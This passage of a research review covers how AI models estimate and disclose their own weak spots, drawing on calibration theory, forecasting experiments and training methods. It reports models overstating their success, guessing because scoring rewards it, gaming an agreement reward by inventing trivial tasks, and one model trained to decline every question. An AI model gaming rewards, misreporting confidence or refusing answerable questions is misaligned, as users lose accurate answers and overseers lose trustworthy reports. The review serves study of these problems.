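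A user might want a range for the chance that an answer is right, such as 85% to 95%. In a related result, Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that, without assumptions about the data, such intervals can't keep shrinking as data accumulate. If a system has exactly a 90% chance of being right on every case, her formula implies that a 95% interval for that chance must have an average length of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many cases the developer has tested. This result also assumes that exact cases don't recur, and it requires the intervals to be correct only on average over cases.

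Under these theorems, a developer cannot certify that a model's confidence is accurate for each case without assuming something about how cases relate to one another. The model's confidence could still separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What is possible for groups chosen in advance

A guarantee is possible when the developer chooses the groups beforehand. *Group-conditional conformal prediction* applies the conformal method separately to each group, comparing a new patient only with held-out patients in the same group. Without this separation, as Vovk points out, a program could advertise an error rate of 5% while being wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and both groups could object.

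A developer could do this for patients with and without chest drains. If the program is worse at finding a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, the sets for those patients will more often contain both "collapsed" and "not collapsed". The output will then show more uncertainty where the program is weak, though the guarantee doesn't improve its diagnoses.

Each group needs its own held-out cases with known answers. For a 95% guarantee, Vovk's formula can't exclude any label until a group has at least 19 such cases. The Adelaide hip audit had only six images of abnormal bones, so with this guarantee the program would have had to answer "fracture or no fracture" for every patient with abnormal bones.

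Groups may also overlap. A patient could belong to "over 80", "no chest drain" and "lying down" at once. Barber and colleagues give such a patient the widest range any of those groups requires. They show that the ranges stay close to the best of this type if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points the collection can divide in every possible way. If the collection is too rich, no method can do substantially better than giving everyone very wide ranges.

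Some newer methods replace strict group membership with weights. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a condition in which a function $h$ weights each case, and the weighted average coverage must match the target. A group is the special case where $h$ is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. This gives developers more freedom, but the result is still an average over cases.

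### Correcting confidence in many groups at once

*Multicalibration* is the equivalent for confidence figures. It requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness, to stop a lender, for instance, from giving everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score. Such scores could be calibrated for the community as a whole while harming the members who would repay a loan.

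Calibration in every possible group would require perfect predictions, so the researchers set two conditions on the groups. Each must make up at least a minimum share of the population, and a program must be able to identify its members efficiently from the information available when the prediction is made. "Patients without a chest drain" could qualify if a program can detect drains on the X-ray, but "patients the model will misdiagnose" would not if the errors become recognisable only after the diagnosis is known.

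A simple algorithm for multicalibration searches for a group and a confidence level at which the average confidence is wrong, corrects the confidence for those cases, and repeats. In the example of 1,000 answers at 90%, the algorithm would lower the 100 weak cases to 45% and raise the others to 95%. A system that abstains below 80% would then abstain on the whole weak subtype.

The process must end because every correction reduces the *Brier error*. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it falls from 0.09 to 0.0675. Developers can also use the Brier error as a reward in training, but multicalibration changes only the confidence figures, not the model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration need not increase the Brier error.

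Adding more groups costs little data, but including smaller ones can cost a lot. In their simplest bound, the number of labelled cases required grows with

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^6\gamma^6}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted calibration error and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles this bound, while halving the smallest group's size multiplies it by 64. The researchers improve on the bound, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict what a developer would need.

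A definition of multicalibration may also allow larger errors in rare groups. Fedorova and colleagues allow an average squared calibration error of $\alpha/\mu$ in a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of the cases. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, typical errors can be about 3 percentage points over all cases but 14 points in a group that makes up 5% of them. A developer who reports that a system is "multicalibrated" should therefore also report the error in each small group that matters.

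Fedorova and colleagues used multicalibration to correct the confidence estimates for Qwen3-8B on four sets of general-knowledge and academic questions. Besides topics, they used features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step. A language model labelled these features. Adding them reduced the Brier error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. Without topic labels, the reasoning features still made the estimates better calibrated across topics than a single overall correction did.

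This is promising for flagging individual cases, even if the written reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as features of the reasoning correlate with errors. It is less useful for disclosing weak subtypes, because a user can't tell before asking a question whether the model's reasoning will consider several answers.

### The value of seeing where a system is reliable

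Gans's economic model puts a value on knowing where a system is reliable. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered *knowledge points* and estimates the answers between them. For a task at position $x$ between knowledge points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at a knowledge point and largest halfway between two adjacent points. Averaged over a gap of length $X$, it is $X/6$. This formula holds if the true answers vary along the line as a Brownian motion, a kind of continuous random walk, and the AI makes the best possible estimate from the points on either side.

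Gans compares the AI to a bridge in which the knowledge points are pylons and longer spans are less safe. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. Their average length is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average length they experience is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

This is the *inspection paradox*. A randomly chosen place is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more room. If the knowledge points are scattered at random (a Poisson process), the gap around a typical task is twice the average gap. A benchmark that weights every gap equally would then report half the error that users experience.

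The paradox depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that the training data cover well, they will encounter fewer long gaps than this calculation implies. A benchmark made of unusually hard questions could also exaggerate the errors users experience.

The spans also show why seeing local reliability is valuable. In Gans's model, using the AI on a task is worth $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. Suppose $q = 1$. The average error on the bridge is 6.8/6, or about 1.13, so a user who must use the AI for every task or none should not use it. Someone who wrongly used the 5-metre average would calculate an error of 0.83, use the AI, and lose about 0.13 per task.

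A user who can see the error on each task would use the AI everywhere on the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of a pylon on the long ones. That covers 43% of tasks and gives an average benefit of about 0.24 per task, counting tasks done without the AI as 0. The AI is the same in both cases, so the whole benefit comes from knowing when to use it. Gans assumes this user sees the error exactly. A noisy signal would help less, and an uninformative one would not help at all.

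Knowing where a system is reliable is most useful when the system is poor or the stakes are high, and becomes less useful as the system improves. But in this model, improvement alone doesn't make reliability more even. Doubling the number of pylons reduces the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance. This result assumes that new knowledge shrinks every gap by the same proportion. A developer who worked on the longest gaps would make reliability more even.

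The usual benchmark may give developers little reason to do that. On a 10-metre stretch with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span, adding a pylon in the middle of the long span reduces the experienced average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. Adding one in the middle of the short span reduces it only to 6.6. Either change leaves three spans with an ordinary average of 3.3 metres, so a benchmark that weights all gaps equally would score both improvements the same.

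The model describes weaknesses caused by too few training examples better than those caused by a spurious correlation. An AI that makes the best estimate from what it knows would not mistake a chest drain for the sign of a collapsed lung. Distance from a known case doesn't explain that failure either, because the training data contained many X-rays of collapsed lungs.

Users seldom see directly how reliable an AI is on a particular kind of task, so Gans also considers how they could learn this by trying the AI on different tasks and checking the results. Each check gives them some information about similar tasks, but they learn slowly when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability differs sharply between similar tasks. They may also stop checking the kinds of task they have learned to avoid, and so fail to notice when a newer version has become reliable on them.

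## Experiments that ask models to recognise their own failures

Researchers can ask a model to forecast whether it will succeed at a task, or to judge afterwards whether it did. Both concern a single case, so they could support a case-level flag. A subtype-level disclosure requires the model to describe the kinds of case it tends to get wrong, with no particular case in front of it. Nearly all the experiments so far test forecasts and judgements.

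### Forecasts, contracts and long tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, so every model tested is at least a year old.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers showed each model 1,140 Python programming tasks, told it not to solve them, and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, the model then attempted the tasks. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model might use it to solve the task first and report the result as a forecast.

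Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still tended to give higher probabilities of success to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models were worse at telling them apart than several of the Llama and GPT models.

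Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from experience when mistakes cost money. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, with one programming task per contract. If the model accepted a contract, it earned a dollar for working code and lost a dollar for code that failed. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation. Across the 512 sequences, the model could solve exactly half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would average $0 per sequence, the same as declining every contract. Accepting only the tasks it could solve would average $4.50.

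By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers it received, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. Yet Sonnet 3.5 had not become better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't, while GPT-4.1 had improved slightly.

A model can earn more by being more cautious, even if it knows no more about its own abilities. Suppose it can solve 50 of 100 tasks, and 35 of those 50 are in the half it considers itself more likely to solve. Each contract earns $1 if the model succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. If it accepts all 100 contracts, it breaks even. If it accepts only those in the higher-rated half, it earns $35 and loses $15, a profit of $20, although it ranks the tasks as before.

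The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money with experience, mostly by declining more contracts. Several smaller models got worse at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. All of the models remained overconfident, even when shown a record of their own failures. Their decisions closely followed their stated probabilities of success, which suggests that they acted on these estimates and that the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

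The choice of tasks limits what the contracts reveal about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, with small adjustments for two models added later. A model could therefore have made a perfect profit by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own weaknesses.

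Longer tasks give a model more evidence about how it is doing. In one experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real software. A model could take up to 70 actions per task, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each action and again after submitting its work.

For most models, these estimates did not improve as the models worked, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. They quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, which improved their discrimination at first, but later they also became confident on tasks they would fail. GPT-4o was the only model to become substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting than after their first action, and models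 that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

### Results on newer models

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success before the work started, while it was under way, or after reading the finished code.

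| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not help any of the three models tell successes from failures. It may have made them worse at it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the code failed. The copy of the model that forecast the result without reading the code had given it a 45% chance of success, because it doubted that the programmer would know the name of an obscure setting. The copy that read the code, which looked plausible, gave it 82%.

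The estimates made during the work show that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The true success rate was 27%, so the average must have been about right at some point between halfway and three quarters. But the estimates fell on both successes and failures, slightly more on the successes, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

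Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so a simple correction to its original figures would have worked better. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad code. A useful flag depends on that difference, but the evidence is again weak because there were so few tasks.

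Some models are much more overconfident than others. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to forecast how long tasks would take them. The models mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. A model that expects to be slow may still be overconfident about the result.

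*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of them scored well below 36 people on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and self-awareness. In the test of knowledge boundaries, a model answers a hard question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. It gets a point if its answer was right and it says yes, or if its answer was wrong and it says no.

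This way of scoring mixes self-knowledge with ability. A model that gets 90% of the questions wrong and always answers no would score 90%, while one that gets 60% right and always answers yes would score 60%. Neither distinguishes the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. To measure self-knowledge separately, the researchers would need to compare how often a model answers yes when it is right and when it is wrong.

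Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Search2Skill*, using what models did instead of what they stated. They gave science questions to four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which could either answer directly or first search for knowledge they lacked. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they ended up getting wrong.

A yes-or-no signal has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the gap, which here gives 0.64 to 0.68. The best forecasts in the study by Kaddour and colleagues scored similarly, although the tasks were very different. If searching sometimes misled the models, the searches themselves would have caused part of the gap, and that part would not show that the models had recognised a weakness.

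### What a forecast can draw on

A model can forecast its failures accurately without any self-knowledge, by judging how hard a task looks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this ability from recognising that a particular attempt is going badly. It tested untrained agents based on a small Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Early in an attempt, the agents' confidence distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail with an AUROC of about 0.83. For several attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in the other. Over whole attempts, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the agents' confidence did.

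Recognising hard tasks is the more relevant ability for weak subtypes, because failures on a weak subtype come from the kind of task rather than from chance. But it's also the ability that another model or a person is most likely to share.

Some of a model's errors can be predicted before it answers. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) studied idioms, metaphors and similar expressions, which language models sometimes take literally. They measured the probability a model assigned to each word of a sentence, and trained a classifier to predict from these probabilities whether the model would misinterpret the sentence. The classifier detected errors that simpler measures of probability missed.

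The model's internal activity contains further information. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the moment it finished reading a question. They then averaged these activations over the questions the model went on to get right ($\mu_{\text{right}}$) and over those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{wrong}}$). The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the score of a new question with activations $h$ is its position along that direction:

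$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the question resembles those the model gets right.

The researchers found the direction using general trivia, and it also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. On these it predicted success better than either the models' stated confidence or a program that saw only the text of the question. A model's score along the direction also tended to be low when it answered "I don't know" unprompted. But the direction failed on school maths word problems, where no method the researchers tried worked well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe related work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features in small Gemma models that separate questions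 the model answers correctly from those it doesn't. Some of these features seem to register whether the model recognises the person or thing in the question.

So a model can contain a usable sign that it is about to fail and still state high confidence. Finding the direction that corresponds to this sign required graded answers, though only about 160 of them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their internal activity. He added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model while it was working, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and an injected concept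 is very different from a weakness at a kind of task.

His definition of introspection requires more than an accurate report. The report must also depend on the internal state it describes, through a route inside the model and not through the model reading its own earlier output. And the model must represent that it is in that state, which takes more than the state causing it to say a certain word. A model trained to call itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but isn't introspecting. Similarly, a model whose training data included research on how models miscount objects in pictures could warn people that it makes this mistake. The warning would be just as useful to them as one based on introspection, but the model could not learn in this way to warn about a weakness that nobody had yet written about.

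### Whether another model would do as well

A model with private information about its errors should predict them better than a similar model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

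The question-only comparison is less informative than it seems. Llama averaged 78.3% on this benchmark, so a predictor that always expected Llama to be right would have done about as well as either model. But Xiao and colleagues found similar results with other models and without training.

Records of past results helped more than self-prediction. A small Qwen model trained on graded answers from eight models predicted correctness better, on average, than versions each trained on a single model's answers. Larger models also improved when the prompt included five similar questions with graded answers. For answers by Google's Gemma 3 27B, these examples raised the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's estimates from 0.725 to 0.796. A model doesn't ordinarily have such a record of its own answers.

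Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like this can hide private information. Pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, and on those questions anything that predicts one model's errors also predicts the other's. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions where two models differed. Classifiers using a model's own activations predicted its factual errors on these questions about 5% better than classifiers using another model's, but they had no advantage on maths problems.

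This is evidence of some private information, but the advantage was small, and it appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions where all the classifiers did much worse than usual. The classifiers also read the activations directly, so the result doesn't show that a model could put the information into words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test closer to self-report, in which two small models were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it after training on the same data.

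Much of what a model doesn't know is also unknown to other models. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 mostly obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They asked each question eight times and counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

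To compare two models, the researchers divided the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different companies, this overlap was between 0.75 and 0.91. The same measure for known facts was between 0.16 and 0.61.

The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast. If two models each lack 85% of the facts, their gaps would overlap by 0.74 even if they were unrelated. The overlap in what models know was further above chance, at 5 to 12 times the expected figure, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for what they don't know. Still, one model's gaps were useful for predicting another's. When one model didn't know a fact, the other didn't know it either 76% to 99% of the time, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the other model knew nothing.

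Questions that every model gets wrong are much rarer in everyday trivia, and their share depends on the topic. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), all 30 models missed the same 4.2% of questions overall, with 7.2% in programming and 0.6% in history.

Another model could therefore warn people about widely shared gaps. It would be less help with a weakness that only one model has, so even a little private information would be valuable there. Models may also share the failure to notice a gap. Before starting work, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested all made the same prediction on 87% of the software tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

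### Errors that models correct only in someone else's text

A model may be able to correct a mistake and still leave it in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors both in user messages and in the model's own unfinished responses. In one example, the model explained that the answer is 2 when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but stopped without correcting the error when it was placed in its own response.

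Tsui measures the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's response})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own response. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

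The blind spot seems to come from training, since most datasets used to train ordinary chat models contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any further training. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors also reduced it, which is some reason to hope that models can learn to admit mistakes.

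However, Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were easy to spot. When he took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Asking a model to review its answer as if a stranger had written it is therefore an easy way to catch slips, but it is unlikely to reveal most of the errors in a weak subtype, where the model often lacks the knowledge or skill to see what is wrong.

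Stronger models don't all favour their own work either. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 percentage points more confident in its own code than in code by other companies' models, while Gemini 3 Pro was 19 points more confident in GPT's code than in its own. Both were overconfident about code from either source.

### Describing a weak subtype in general terms

Direct tests of whether a model can name its own weak subtypes seem to be very rare, if any exist. The closest result comes from Ye and colleagues. When one of their Qwen3 models searched for help and still got a question wrong, it stated which capability it had lacked. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, made its own diagnosis after seeing several attempts and the correct solution. On average, the two diagnoses matched on 14.3% of all the questions.

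That figure is a share of all questions, not the success rate of the diagnoses. The model was also describing what one question required, which it could do without knowing that it fails on most questions of that kind.

Language models can list weaknesses when given the evidence. *EvalTree* (2025) and *TIDE* (2026) give a model questions that another model failed and passed, and prompt it to describe the other model's weaknesses. This is slice discovery, with the slices described in words. The knowledge comes from the graded results, so any capable model could do the job.

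Success on single cases doesn't show that a model knows its weak subtypes, because AUROC is another average. The system from the earlier example, with 20 of its 39 errors in its weak subtype, has an AUROC of 0.74 if it states 60% confidence on the whole weak subtype and 98% on everything else. Its AUROC is also 0.74 if it instead states 60% confidence on the 19 errors outside the weak subtype and 98% on everything else, including every case inside it. Only the first version flags the cases that users need to know about. The AUROCs from the experiments above can't distinguish between the two versions, because researchers calculated them over whole benchmarks and not for each kind of task.

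A model could also describe a weakness correctly but fail to account for it when judging individual answers. It might state that it is unreliable at counting objects in pictures, then report 98% confidence in every count. The general warning about counting would be good, but the confidence reports would be useless for flagging which counts are likely to be wrong.

Even a model that accurately flags individual cases it may get wrong usually can't describe what they have in common, because it keeps no record of its cases from one conversation to the next. A developer could collect the flagged cases and look for a pattern, but the collection would include only failures the model had suspected. It would miss any subtype on which the model did poorly but was always confident. For example, a program that had learned to treat the absence of a chest drain as good evidence of health might never flag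 untreated collapsed lungs.

A direct test would be to ask a model which subtypes of a task it does poorly on, before it sees any graded answers, and then measure its accuracy on those subtypes and on others. The test would also need a comparison list written by a different model, because a model could otherwise do well by repeating weaknesses that language models are widely known to share.

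## Training models to admit what they cannot do

Language models already hedge more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but the difference is too small to be much use. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when they weren't asked how sure they were. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Whether training can improve on this depends largely on what it rewards.

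### Why guessing pays

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, often uses the same scoring.

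Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The system in the earlier example is right on 60% of a weak subtype, which makes up 5% of its cases, and on 98% of everything else. With a 90% threshold, answering a weak case loses 3 points on average, and answering any other case gains 0.8. The system scores 0.61 per question if it answers everything and 0.76 if it declines the weak subtype. With a 50% threshold, a wrong answer loses only one point and answering a weak case still gains 0.2 on average, so declining those cases would lower the score. The penalty favors declining the weak subtype only if the threshold is higher than the system's accuracy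 on it.

Scoring explains why models guess when they lack an answer, but not why they lack it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model fitted to error-free text would still make some errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate they derive depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays do, a model trained only to continue text should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models are therefore weak on this subtype of facts, but a user could not recognise which facts belong to it.

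### How little a rare subtype changes the score

Developers can also ask the model for a confidence figure and reward the figure's accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* does this by giving the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The Brier error is one such rule. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $q$, its expected value is

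$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can reduce the last term to zero by stating $q = p$.

On the subtype with 60% accuracy, stating 95% confidence has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. Stating 60% has a loss of 0.24, about a third less. But if the subtype makes up 5% of the cases, learning to state 60% there lowers the average loss by only 0.05 × 0.1225, or about 0.006. Chance alone can shift the average loss on a 500-case test by about twice that much. If the reward also includes a point for each right answer, six more right answers in every 1,000 would add as much from those points alone.

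Penalizing wrong answers gives a somewhat stronger signal. With the 90% threshold, declining the weak subtype gained 0.15 points per question, on a scale where right and wrong answers are ten points apart. If they were one point apart, the gain would be 0.015.

A model can still learn a weak subtype when the average gain is small if it can recognise the cases, because each one pushes its confidence in the same direction. A developer can also add more examples of the subtype, but only if someone has found it.

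### From refusal tuning to calibration rewards

Early attempts used labelled examples instead of rewards. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave a set of training questions to LLaMA-family models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They added "I am sure" to the questions a model got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, then trained the model on these labelled examples. To test the models on unfamiliar subjects, they used half of the subject areas in each of two datasets for training and the other half for testing.

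Refusal tuning gave mixed gains on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers ranked answers by confidence and measured accuracy among the most confident ones, averaged over different cut-offs. By this measure, refusal tuning beat ordinary training in four of six comparisons. On one dataset it raised the largest model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the mid-sized model's from 78.1 to 74.6. The accuracy figures count only questions the model answered, so they don't show how many it refused but could have answered correctly.

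Another version of the method labelled each question by how much a model's answers differed when it was asked ten times. This version generally scored higher, though it can't detect errors that the model repeats every time.

Calibration rewards let the model learn its confidence while it is learning the task. The Brier error alone has a loophole, because an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, has no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

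$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right gets a higher average reward.

They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares this training with training that rewards only right answers. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

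| Reward and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, trained task | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With calibration, trained task | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answers only, six other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With calibration, six other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The improvement in AUROC carried over almost completely to unfamiliar tasks, but calibration improved only partly as much. On the six other datasets, stated confidence was still wrong by 21 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the version with the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks had first been trained on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. But its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

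*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated before this kind of training and that developers mainly need to avoid spoiling that calibration. Damani and colleagues' results only partly support this. Rewarding right answers did raise calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, from 0.40 to 0.46. But the error was already large before that training, so even if the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated, its stated confidence was not.

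A model with a calibration error of only 0.03 could still be overconfident on a subtype it handles poorly, because overconfidence of 35 points on 5% of cases adds at most 0.0175 to the error. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, but it keeps the Brier reward, which gives the model only a weak incentive to be well calibrated on rare subtypes.

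### Agreement as a reward

All these methods need questions with known answers. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to do without them. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority.

After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's later judgements matched its original labels 43.1% of the time, up from 33.6%. The 28% improvement the researchers report is relative, and the absolute gain is 9.5 percentage points. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by similar amounts.

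The outside test is the better evidence because the reward measures agreement, not correctness. A model that says "feasible" eight times about a task it always fails gets the full reward. The models also raised their agreement by inventing very easy or very hard tasks, which the researchers had to filter out.

The infeasible tasks also differ from weak subtypes. One asks for the exact cause of a mass extinction, with irrefutable evidence, which nobody could supply. Another asks how to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model should refuse to help with even if it can. Learning to recognise such requests wouldn't teach a model that it miscounts objects in pictures.

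### Training a model to decline

A simpler idea is to give a right answer 1 point, an "I don't know" $c$ points and a wrong answer 0. The model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above $c$. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning often fails to produce this behaviour. With $c$ at 0.4, a small Qwen model learned to decline every question. Early in training, a model that solves few problems earns more by declining, and once it always declines, it stops making the attempts it could learn from.

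Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{right}) + c\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so always declining is no longer a good strategy. The researchers trained one model at several values of $c$, pairing each value with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

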